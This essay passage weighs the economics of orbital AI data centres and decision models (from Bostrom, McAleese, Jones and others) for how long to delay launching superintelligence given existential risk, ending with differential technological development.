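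### Growth that most people never see

World output could pass Christiano's test without most people becoming better off. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models a future in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Output then grows because computing power grows, while wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace each worker. Workers in the United States receive about 60 percent of national income. If the economy grew tenfold while total wages stayed the same, their share would fall to 6 percent.

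AI might not have that effect before it can do everything. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, say it might make the skills of a few experts even more valuable, or help many more people do good work in health care, law, design and the skilled trades. They expect some of both, and think the balance depends on how people develop and use AI.

The living-standards milestone could also come without a visible jump in output. An extra dollar a day for everyone in extreme poverty, even if it all came from new output rather than redistribution, would add very little to the world economy compared with the 100 percent growth over four years that Christiano's test requires. Conversely, output could double in four years and leave those people as poor as before if the new income went to the owners of data centres.

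## Does AI progress need energy and computing in space?

Even a company that can buy unlimited chips needs electricity to run them, and Elon Musk thinks Earth will soon be unable to supply enough. In a memo about SpaceX's February 2026 takeover of his AI company xAI, quoted by Scientific American, Musk wrote that AI's demand for electricity "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions, even in the near term", without hardship for communities and the environment. SpaceX had just asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as solar-powered data centres.

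If Musk is right, a large space industry may have to come before superintelligence. That would be a causal requirement for satellites rather than a town on Mars.

### A million tonnes a year

TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* gives the calculation behind the plan. SpaceX would launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, each tonne carrying 100 kilowatts of computing, adding 100 gigawatts a year. If used continuously, 100 gigawatts would equal about a fifth of American electricity production. According to Universe Today, Musk imagines a launch every hour with 200 tonnes on board, which comes to 1.75 million tonnes a year, more than the plan requires.

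The multiplication is right, but 100 kilowatts per tonne looks too high. It allows 10 kilograms of satellite for each kilowatt, including the solar panels, radiators and chips. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the most detailed independent assessment, estimates that panels like those on SpaceX's newest Starlink satellites weigh 17.6 kilograms for every kilowatt they can still deliver after five years. Much lighter panels might weigh 8.4 kilograms per kilowatt and the best radiators 2.8, for a total of 11.2 kilograms without the chips.

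In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches put about 4 gigawatts into orbit. At 150 tonnes per launch, that is about 24 kilowatts per tonne, a quarter of Musk's figure. At that ratio, adding 100 gigawatts a year would take about 4 million tonnes a year, or 75 launches a day.

The satellites also wear out. If each lasts five years, as Starlink satellites do, launching 100 gigawatts a year builds up to at most 500 gigawatts, after which new satellites only replace old ones.

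### Launch prices

Forethought puts the current price of launching to orbit at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. It estimates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid solar power on Earth if the launch price fell to about $250 per kilogram, and that an orbital data centre would cost the same as one on Earth at about $100. SpaceX could reach $100 if it flew both the booster and the upper stage of its Starship rocket about ten times each. By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times and SpaceX had reused one booster, but it had never reused an upper stage, which has to survive re-entry from orbit.

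Google has its own plan for computing in orbit, called Project Suncatcher. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, set out the engineering and estimated how launch prices might fall. SpaceX's price per kilogram has dropped by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched doubled. Starting from $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes, the price after n more doublings is

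price = $1,800 × 0.8^n

For the launch price to fall to $200 per kilogram, the total mass SpaceX has launched must double nearly ten times, to about 370,000 tonnes. That would take 180 Starship launches a year until about 2035, but American regulators currently allow 145. This estimate assumes that the price falls 20 percent with each doubling. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that other reasonable starting points give rates between 18 and 24 percent. At 18 percent, SpaceX would have to launch about 860,000 tonnes.

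At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink-type satellite would cost about $800 per kilowatt for each year it operates. That is comparable to the $570 to $3,000 a year that American data centres pay for a kilowatt of power. At $3,600 per kilogram, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues take as the current price, the launch would cost $14,700 per kilowatt per year. These figures cover only the launch, and SpaceX or Google would also have to pay to build the satellite.

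### Sunlight, heat and broken chips

Orbit is attractive because it offers more sunlight. A satellite that circles above the line between day and night is almost always in the sun, and Forethought estimates that its panels produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on Earth. The panels would still have to cover a very large area. An engineering professor quoted by Goldman (2026), in *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, put it at one square kilometre per gigawatt, but it is nearly four square kilometres with the panel efficiency that Google's researchers assume.

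Getting rid of heat is harder than on Earth because there is no air to carry it away. A satellite has to radiate its heat, and a flat panel that radiates from both sides gets rid of

P = 2εσT⁴ − A

watts per square metre. T is the panel's temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, ε is 0.92 for a suitable white paint, and A is the heat the panel absorbs from the sun and Earth. By Forethought's figures, P is 633 watts at 20°C and 866 watts at 40°C. A gigawatt of chips would need a little over one square kilometre of radiators at the higher temperature.

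*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) calls cooling the largest structural constraint on orbital computing. It notes that the International Space Station's radiators can remove only 70 kilowatts of heat, about half of what one rack of Nvidia servers gives off. Forethought expects radiators to make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, because it assumes they can be at least 13 times lighter than the station's for the same cooling. Nobody has flown such radiators on this scale. If they can't be built and launches cost $250 per kilogram, cooling would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $3 billion on Earth. Orbital computing would then still be physically possible, but it might be unprofitable.

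Repairs may be a bigger problem. When a chip fails on Earth, a technician replaces it. Forethought uses a failure rate of 9 percent a year, based on a large Meta cluster. At that rate, a satellite without repairs loses 38 percent of its computing power in five years. Nishball and colleagues think 3 to 6 percent of chips a year need human attention, which would mean losing 14 to 27 percent over the same period. The panels and radiators that served the failed chips also go to waste.

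Radiation seems more likely to make the chips produce errors than to destroy them. Google's researchers put one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam, and it suffered no permanent damage from 20 times the dose it would receive in five years in orbit. But it made silent errors, at a rate equivalent to about nine a year in orbit. That rate hardly matters when a chatbot is answering one person's question. But if 10,000 such chips spent 90 days training a model, an error would occur about every six minutes, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study. Forethought expects error correction to deal with the problem.

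Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Commercial links between satellites carry up to 100 gigabits per second, about a hundredth of what Google's design needs. Google would therefore fly satellites only 100 to 200 metres apart, in clusters of about 81. In a laboratory test, its researchers sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short distance. Forethought expects early orbital data centres to run finished models instead of training new ones. These centres could still speed up training indirectly by answering customers' requests, freeing more chips on Earth for research.

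### What the whole thing would cost

Forethought compared the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years:

| Location and power supply | Cost, in billions |
|---|---|
| Earth, from the grid | $37.6 |
| Earth, own solar and gas | $36.8 |
| Earth, own solar and batteries | $42.5 |
| Orbit, launches at $250 per kg | $48.2 |
| Orbit, launches at $100 per kg | $35.0 |
| Orbit, launches at $50 per kg | $30.3 |

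The computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every row, so moving to orbit saves at most 18 percent compared with the cheapest option on Earth. The two cheaper orbital cases assume engineers can make the equipment 17 and 54 percent lighter.

Other estimates are mostly less favourable. Nishball and colleagues calculate that computing in orbit now costs more than four times as much as on Earth, and expect the costs to be equal in about 2040. In July 2026, a public cost model by the engineer Andrew McCalip, which TechTarget cites, put the cost of a gigawatt at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on Earth. The consultancy Bain puts the extra cost at only about 50 percent for a smaller system and thinks orbit could start to become cheaper than Earth by the mid-2030s. BCG, another consultancy, expects satellites to have 10 to 15 percent of the AI data centre market by 2040.

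Forethought is the most optimistic of these about dates. It thinks orbital data centres could compete within three to five years if Starship's development goes well, but still expects them to be a negligible part of the total before 2030. Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Josep Miquel Jornet, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, told Goldman that this was not realistic at the scale promised, and that a handful of satellites forming "a tiny data center" was more likely.

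### Tests and permits in late 2026

The hardware in orbit so far is tiny. The start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia chip in 2025, and a Chinese project has run one of Alibaba's AI models on a group of 12 satellites. Google's first prototype went up on 1 October 2026 with four AI chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month, it had returned its first AI response (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). Four chips can't test the links between satellites that training would depend on.

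On 25 November the FCC approved SpaceX's constellation of a million orbital data centre satellites, now called Starmind. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, had asked for a review of how so many launches and re-entries would affect the atmosphere. The FCC replied that astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

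The deadlines in the licence are generous. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX will presumably try to go faster, but even the first deadline falls years after many forecasters expect superintelligence.

### How much power Earth can supply

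Nishball and colleagues estimate that data centres outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 gigawatts in 2030. They expect AI's share of the world's electricity to rise from about 0.3 percent to just under 5 percent over the same period. If training a superintelligence took 10 gigawatts, it would be a huge project but would use only 3 percent of the 338 gigawatts.

AI computing is currently short of chips. Nishball and colleagues find that more power and data center space is now available than chip factories can fill, and they don't expect the shortage to ease much until 2032 to 2034. Putting computing in orbit would not help, because satellites need the same chips as data centers on the ground.

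AI companies can also afford expensive electricity. A gigawatt of AI computing can bring in $12 billion to $13 billion a year, and its electricity costs about $1.3 billion at $150 per megawatt-hour. If the grid has no spare capacity, a company can pay more for its own gas turbines, solar panels and batteries. According to Forethought, Epoch AI doesn't regard power as a fundamental limit either, for much the same reason.

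Musk has a better case if the obstacle is permission. A new data centre in northern Virginia can wait about seven years for a grid connection, and by mid-2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed American projects worth more than $98 billion. Patrick Bowen, head of the chip company Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX doesn't have to be cheaper than Earth, only faster. If construction on Earth peaks in 2028 and stays low for decades, most growth moves to orbit in a model by Nishball and colleagues. But xAI got its Memphis data centre running in 122 days by using gas turbines on site. Rocket launches also need permission, and Forethought thinks regulators would have to raise the limit on Starship launches at least 35-fold.

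The energy available on Earth would eventually limit computing, but that limit is far above present use. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could collect 100 times present energy use from sunlight here, which is about 2,000 terawatts. That is roughly 6,000 times the 338 gigawatts that might be available to data centres in 2030. If data centres' power use doubled every year from then on, they would reach the limit in the early 2040s. Google's researchers think the sunniest low orbits have room for terawatts of computing, far less than 2,000, so anyone who had outgrown Earth would have to build much further out.

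The first superintelligence probably wouldn't need nearly that much power. Even if orbital computing becomes cheaper than computing on Earth in the 2030s, AI companies would choose it only to save money. An energy shortage on Earth could limit AI's growth long after it has surpassed people, but by then AI could help build whatever it needed in space.

### A million satellites and nobody on board

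In a statement quoted in DFJ Growth's *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity’s Future*, Musk said the satellites would "fund and enable" his older ambition of bases on the Moon and a civilisation on Mars. In that plan AI computing comes first and pays for the settlement, whereas people who want a settlement before superintelligence need the opposite order.

The satellites would not insure humanity against a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, because nobody would live on them, and their computers would fail within years without replacements from Earth. A hostile superintelligence could even run on those computers. Cheaper rockets would help settlement, because a Starship that can carry satellites can also carry supplies to Mars, but somebody would still have to build a town there that could survive without supplies from Earth.

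## How long is it worth waiting?

A self-sustaining town on Mars might take a century to build. Nearly everyone alive today would die before it was finished, and humanity would still face the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics throughout. Waiting could still be right if it made superintelligence much safer. Whether it is right depends on how quickly the danger from superintelligence falls, how much other danger builds up in the meantime, and whose losses count.

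### The basic rule

Let P(t) be the launch risk, the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if people launch it t years from now. Let h be the background hazard, the yearly chance that something else ends humanity first. A good outcome requires surviving both the wait and the launch, so its probability is

e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t))

Waiting makes the first factor smaller, and makes the second larger if safety research is lowering the launch risk. The best date is when the two effects balance:

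−P′(t) = h × (1 − P(t))

The left side is how fast the launch risk is falling, and the right side is the yearly chance of losing a launch that would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the left side is larger.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, so that P(t) = 0.5 × e^(−0.05t). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to h ÷ (h + 0.05). If h is 0.1 percent a year, this threshold is about 2 percent, and the risk takes 65 years to reach it. If h is 2.5 percent a year, the threshold is 33 percent, and the risk reaches it in 8 years.

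The two hazards correspond to different moral views. On an impersonal view, h is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and 0.1 percent a year is plausible. On a person-affecting view, ordinary deaths count too, because someone who dies a year before superintelligence cures ageing gets nothing from the cure, even if humanity flourishes. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so their yearly risk of death is roughly 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent.

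| Wait | Launch risk | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | Chance that an average person alive today survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 years | 34% | 66% | 54% |
| 20 years | 18% | 80% | 49% |
| 65 years | 2% | 92% | 19% |
| 100 years | 0.3% | 90% | 8% |

The two views conflict severely over waits longer than 20 years, but they conflict less over short delays than their best launch dates suggest. Compared with launching now, a 20-year wait lowers the average living person's chance by about one percentage point and raises humanity's by 30 points.

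The rule leaves out the value of life during the wait. Someone who lives another 30 good years and then dies before the launch still had those years, so following the rule means launching slightly too early. The rule also treats h as constant, which makes any gamble with some chance of success better than waiting forever.

Governments may use a value of h in between. A government that estimates a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch after 22 years in this example, at a risk of 17 percent. That might be reasonable for the government but far too early for humanity.

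### Waiting for a milestone

The 65-year wait is not an argument for settling Mars first, because the benefit comes from alignment research, which can go on whether or not anyone builds a town there. To justify waiting for the milestone itself, its supporters have to show that it would lower the launch risk. If nothing else changes, a milestone that lowers the risk from P₀ to P₁ is worth waiting for only if it takes less than

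ln((1 − P₁) ÷ (1 − P₀)) ÷ h

years. Starting from a launch risk of 50 percent, the longest worthwhile waits are:

| Launch risk after the milestone | If h is 0.1% | If h is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 years | 10 months |
| 45% | 95 years | 4 years |
| 20% | 470 years | 19 years |

The middle row fits a Mars town that has a 90 percent chance of dying out if a hostile superintelligence kills everyone on Earth. Such a town would lower the risk of extinction from 50 to 45 percent. On an impersonal view, it would be worth waiting up to 95 years for, slightly less than the century or more in the estimate Gottlieb cites. The wait would be worthwhile if a million people were living on Mars by 2050, as Musk hopes, and could survive without Earth. On a person-affecting view, nobody expects a town soon enough to justify the wait.

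A reliable agreement between the leading countries could lower the launch risk much more, since it would remove much of the pressure to neglect safety. If it brought the risk down to 20 percent, even people who cared only about those now alive should be willing to wait up to 19 years for it, well over the ten-year delay in Plan A.

Ending extreme poverty would change little inside the companies that build AI, so the top row is probably closest. Raising the poorest people's incomes to $8.30 a day would take about half a century at 2 percent growth, which is too long on either view.

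### McAleese's estimates

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) was an early attempt to quantify the tradeoff. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he put the natural risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars at 0.0001 percent a year. By these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 10,000 times as much risk as it added.

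Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics bring the total state risk to about 0.003 percent a year, which is still 300 times smaller than the gain from alignment research. At that rate, humanity could wait 1,000 years and face a cumulative state risk of only about 3 percent.

The answer changes once the risks from other dangerous new technologies are included. McAleese added up Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers and got about 8 percent for this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly, all the risks other than AI come to about 0.09 percent a year, almost the same as the lower hazard in the example above. Waiting 50 years would still be worthwhile, since it would add about 4 percentage points of other risk and remove nearly all the risk from AI. But waiting 1,000 years would carry more than a 50 percent chance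 of catastrophe.

The risk from new technologies may not be spread evenly over time, however. Suppose someone develops a weapon next year with a 4 percent chance of ending humanity, and an aligned superintelligence could prevent this if launched first. Delaying the launch until after the weapon arrives would add up to 4 percentage points of risk in exchange for one point of progress on alignment. McAleese concluded that delay helps if the other technological risks are low or falling, while speed might help if they are high or rising. Slowing all dangerous technologies together would avoid the problem, if governments could enforce it.

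The figure of one percentage point a year is little more than a guess. More researchers would speed up progress, and their experiments should become more relevant as AI gets closer to superintelligence. But they will probably solve the easiest problems first, which would slow later progress. McAleese assumed that, overall, progress would be roughly steady. His case for some delay doesn't depend on the exact rate, because even a tenth of it would slightly exceed the yearly risk from other causes, if that risk is spread evenly over time.

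### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing asks when a launch would be best for people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so doing without superintelligence isn't safe for them either. He assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching now has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

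(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

This threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence improves medicine. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. The threshold also depends on how many people receive the treatment. If only one in ten did, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77 percent.

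Few people face a choice between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also calculated the best delay if safety research keeps lowering the launch risk. Unlike the basic rule, his model counts the years people live while they wait:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
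| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but his formula gives 31.)

The longest delays are worthwhile when the risk is high and safety research lowers it slowly. If research is fast, most of the reduction comes within a few years, so waiting longer adds little. Long delays are also hard to justify when research is very slow, because people die during the wait while the risk falls only slightly.

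Counting the years before launch barely changes the best delay when a successful launch would add 1,400 years of life. In the earlier example, with a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best delay rises from 8.1 to 8.7 years. But if a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the best delay would be 30 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on a cure for ageing than on superintelligence being useful in general.

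The best delay also depends on how much people value the distant future. If they discount each year by 3 percent, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years to them today, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the 97 percent threshold falls to 44 percent. For a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, this discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good, launching at once is best again. If people also value each additional year of life somewhat less than the one before, the best delay is 4.4 years. If the risk instead falls by 50 percent a year, the same changes move the best date by less than a year.

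### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once an AI is ready to launch. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. With the real system available, they can test it, adjust it, and use its abilities in their own work. The easiest discoveries soon run out, so the first months of a pause are worth more than later ones.

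In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the AI is ready after five years, during which the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next twelve months, 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year from then on. If it starts at 50 percent, it is about 30 percent when the AI is ready and 15 percent after a pause of 16 months, when launching is the best choice in the model.

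If people in this scenario could skip the first five years and have the AI ready immediately, they should do so and then pause for about four years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch roughly 11 months earlier than if the AI had arrived on schedule.

The argument depends on people actually pausing. A company that hurries because it expects to pause later may find that a competitor is two months behind and does not plan to pause. It would then have given up years of slower safety research without getting the faster research it expected during the pause. Bostrom himself says that the leading companies are only a few months apart.

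Safety tests could also replace a fixed launch date. In another version of the model, researchers don't know the launch risk, and test the AI each time their work has lowered the risk by a further 20 percent. A dangerous AI is more likely to fail, so repeated failures lead to a longer wait. In one scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the pause by two years, at slightly greater risk. In both, the decision to launch depends on evidence about the AI, which a settlement on Mars would not provide.

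### Who would gain from waiting

The best launch date for the average person isn't best for everyone. In the example with a 50 percent risk that falls by 5 percent a year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about 15 years, while someone who expects to live another 10 should want to launch at once.

Bostrom adds that people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. Poor people also tend to have fewer years left than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for superintelligence is earlier. This is a problem for anyone who wants to raise living standards before superintelligence, because the people they want to help may have the most reason not to wait. The problem is smaller for those who doubt that the benefits would reach poor countries.

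If people knew that ordinary medical research would soon slow ageing by 90 percent, they would expect to lose less by waiting 50 years for superintelligence than they do now by waiting 10. Most people count health as part of living standards, so higher living standards could make them more willing to wait for safe superintelligence, even without making the technology safer.

### Footnote 21

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the launch risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader thought this undermined the whole argument. If a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is acceptable in exchange for very long lives, then by the same calculation it is acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that horrifying. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations,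 the gamble is even worse than the certain killing, which would leave 3 percent of people alive who could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He also saw a moral difference between killing a random group of people and allowing technology to progress. In the reader's version, people's lives turn out extremely unequal, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

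These differences only partly answer the objection. In the later models, the best choice can still be to launch at a high risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch for existing people is when it is still 32 percent. A company that launches superintelligence also chooses to expose everyone to a known danger, which is more than letting technology progress.

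### Häggström's critique

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had emphasised for decades. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which question to answer first, at a time when companies are trying to build superintelligence.

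Häggström also argues that the model measures well-being and ignores what people want. He suspects that most people would think it was crazy to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand years of life. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

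Bostrom has answered similar complaints by saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He says it may be one part of a more complex view, and he thinks working out what each part implies is useful. He had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He says in the paper that the models do not by themselves support any policy.

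A philosopher can reasonably study one moral view at a time, and the paper's title does refer to "existing people", but existing people care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom considers their concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, because people who love their grandchildren would wait longer, while those who love their grandparents would wait less. Concern for people who haven't been born isn't offset in this way.

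Even a modest concern for future generations makes it worth waiting much longer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations could wait about 22 years instead of 9. The risk at launch would then be 17 percent instead of 32.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weaknesses. A surgeon asks the patient first, and if the operation fails, the patient's family goes on living. The comparison also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. Adding such outcomes to the model would lower the risk worth taking, perhaps by a lot, although nobody knows how likely they are.

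### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Chad Jones compares the risk of extinction with gains in income and health. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year people use it. Under these assumptions, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption, so people should start using it.

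When they should stop depends on γ, which again measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich at a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the ratio is only five, so they shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones made up both yearly risk figures for illustration.

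Jones also considered a one-time risk at launch. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, launching is better than never launching if the risk is below 4.9 percent. Infinite wealth would raise this limit only to 7.1 percent, because money can add only a limited amount of value to a life. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would be 29 percent, since additional years don't lose their value in the same way. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), addresses the same question of when to continue with AI and when to stop.

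Jones leaves safety progress out of the calculation, but it can be added. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, it drops below 29 percent after about 11 years and below 4.9 percent after about 46. These are the earliest dates when launching would be better than never launching, though waiting longer might be better still. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives should therefore be willing to wait much longer.

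In this model, giving more weight to future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but can raise it above 90 percent if AI does. The acceptable risk rises in the second case because people in the model keep having children at the same rate, so longer lives lead to a larger population, and Jones counts the additional people as a benefit. If people had fewer children as they lived longer and the population stayed the same, most of this benefit would disappear.

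Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree and that their view could justify lower limits.

### Future generations and the pace of safety research

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considered delay from an impersonal perspective. Bostrom now summarises the paper as saying that even very long delays can be best in theory if they lower existential risk. If a good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable, waiting 10 million years would lose only 1 percent of its value. Lowering the risk of losing all of it from 50 to 40 percent would raise its expected value by a fifth. On this view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

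This is compatible with his advice that year to build superintelligence as soon as possible, because he thought doing so would lower the overall risk. Even for someone who accepts the impersonal view, then, whether to wait also depends on how waiting affects the launch risk.

With a launch risk that starts at 50 percent, the basic rule gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Impersonal view (h = 0.1%) | Person-affecting view (h = 2.5%) |
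|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once |
| 1% | 170 years | At once |
| 5% | 65 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 23 years | 8 years |

If waiting achieves nothing, both views favour an immediate launch, even at a risk of 50 percent. They disagree most when safety research is slow but steady, because future generations can benefit from a century of small improvements that nobody alive today would live to see. If the launch risk falls by 20 percent a year, the launch dates they recommend are only 15 years apart.

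Waiting could also make the launch riskier. Like Bostrom, McAleese worries that cheaper chips would let small, less careful teams build superintelligence. Suppose a ten-year halt stopped the leading companies but not the chip factories, and this raised the launch risk from 50 to 55 percent. Launching at once would then be better on both views. But if the halt also covered the factories and the risk fell to 30 percent, the halt would be better on both views.

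## Can societies choose the order in which technologies arrive?

Working out how long to delay superintelligence is useful only if somebody can delay it. People who want a milestone to come first assume that governments or companies can hold AI back or speed up the milestone. Bostrom's preference for superintelligence before nanotechnology assumes the same kind of control. If Vinge was right that competition defeats every attempt to stop AI development, nobody decides the order, whatever people prefer.

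Some technologies must arrive in a fixed order because one depends on another, as telescopes depend on clear glass. Other sequences are closer to accidents. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. As Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development*, the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have done the same. Vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas terrible epidemics. Sandberg also imagines a world that had space rockets before nuclear weapons, where people might have settled other planets before they could destroy this one. But nobody chose the order in which these technologies arrived, and the fact that it could have been different doesn't mean that anyone could have controlled it.

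### Slowing one technology and speeding up another

When Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002, he wrote that it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). A single breach of a ban on self-copying nanobots could be fatal. He thought people could still affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive.

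Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues restated the idea in 2022 as a principle, which Sandberg quotes: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." The principle concerns how one technology changes the danger of another, rather than whether each is good or bad by itself. For example, encryption that quantum computers can't break has little use today, but it will be very useful if it arrives before those computers do.

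Sandberg would put more effort into speeding up protection than into holding back danger, partly because speeding up protection takes less agreement. Suppose 20 laboratories could each build something harmful, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be a good idea. If they decide independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. If ten foundations could each pay for a useful safeguard, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of seeing its value, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one pays. This advantage applies only to safeguards that a single funder can afford, which rules out a self-sustaining town on Mars.

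The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI in August 2025. Its *Preparing for Launch* argues that the order in which AI gains abilities may matter as much as which ones it gains. An AI that finds flaws in software can help hackers break in or help programmers fix them, so it matters a lot who gets to use it first. Governments can influence the order because AI improves fastest where training data are plentiful and answers are easy to check. Releasing scientific data that now sit on government hard drives would therefore make some abilities arrive sooner.

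IFP also thinks the original idea of differential development gives too little weight to the harm done by slow progress. It cites an estimate that a list of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Its main example of success is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, more than ten times as fast as usual. The programme is good evidence that a government can speed up a technology it wants, but weaker evidence that it can hold back one that companies want.

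### Telling protection from danger

Steering also requires knowing which technologies protect people. Nielsen finds that well-informed people disagree about this, often because each side thinks the answer is obvious. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be readier to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help users keep up with AI, or let a government or company control them. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence and surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether such judgements mostly follow the fears of the time, since people in 2002 worried more about nanotechnology.

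Specialists also make wrong predictions about the effects of technologies. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later drew on it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones.

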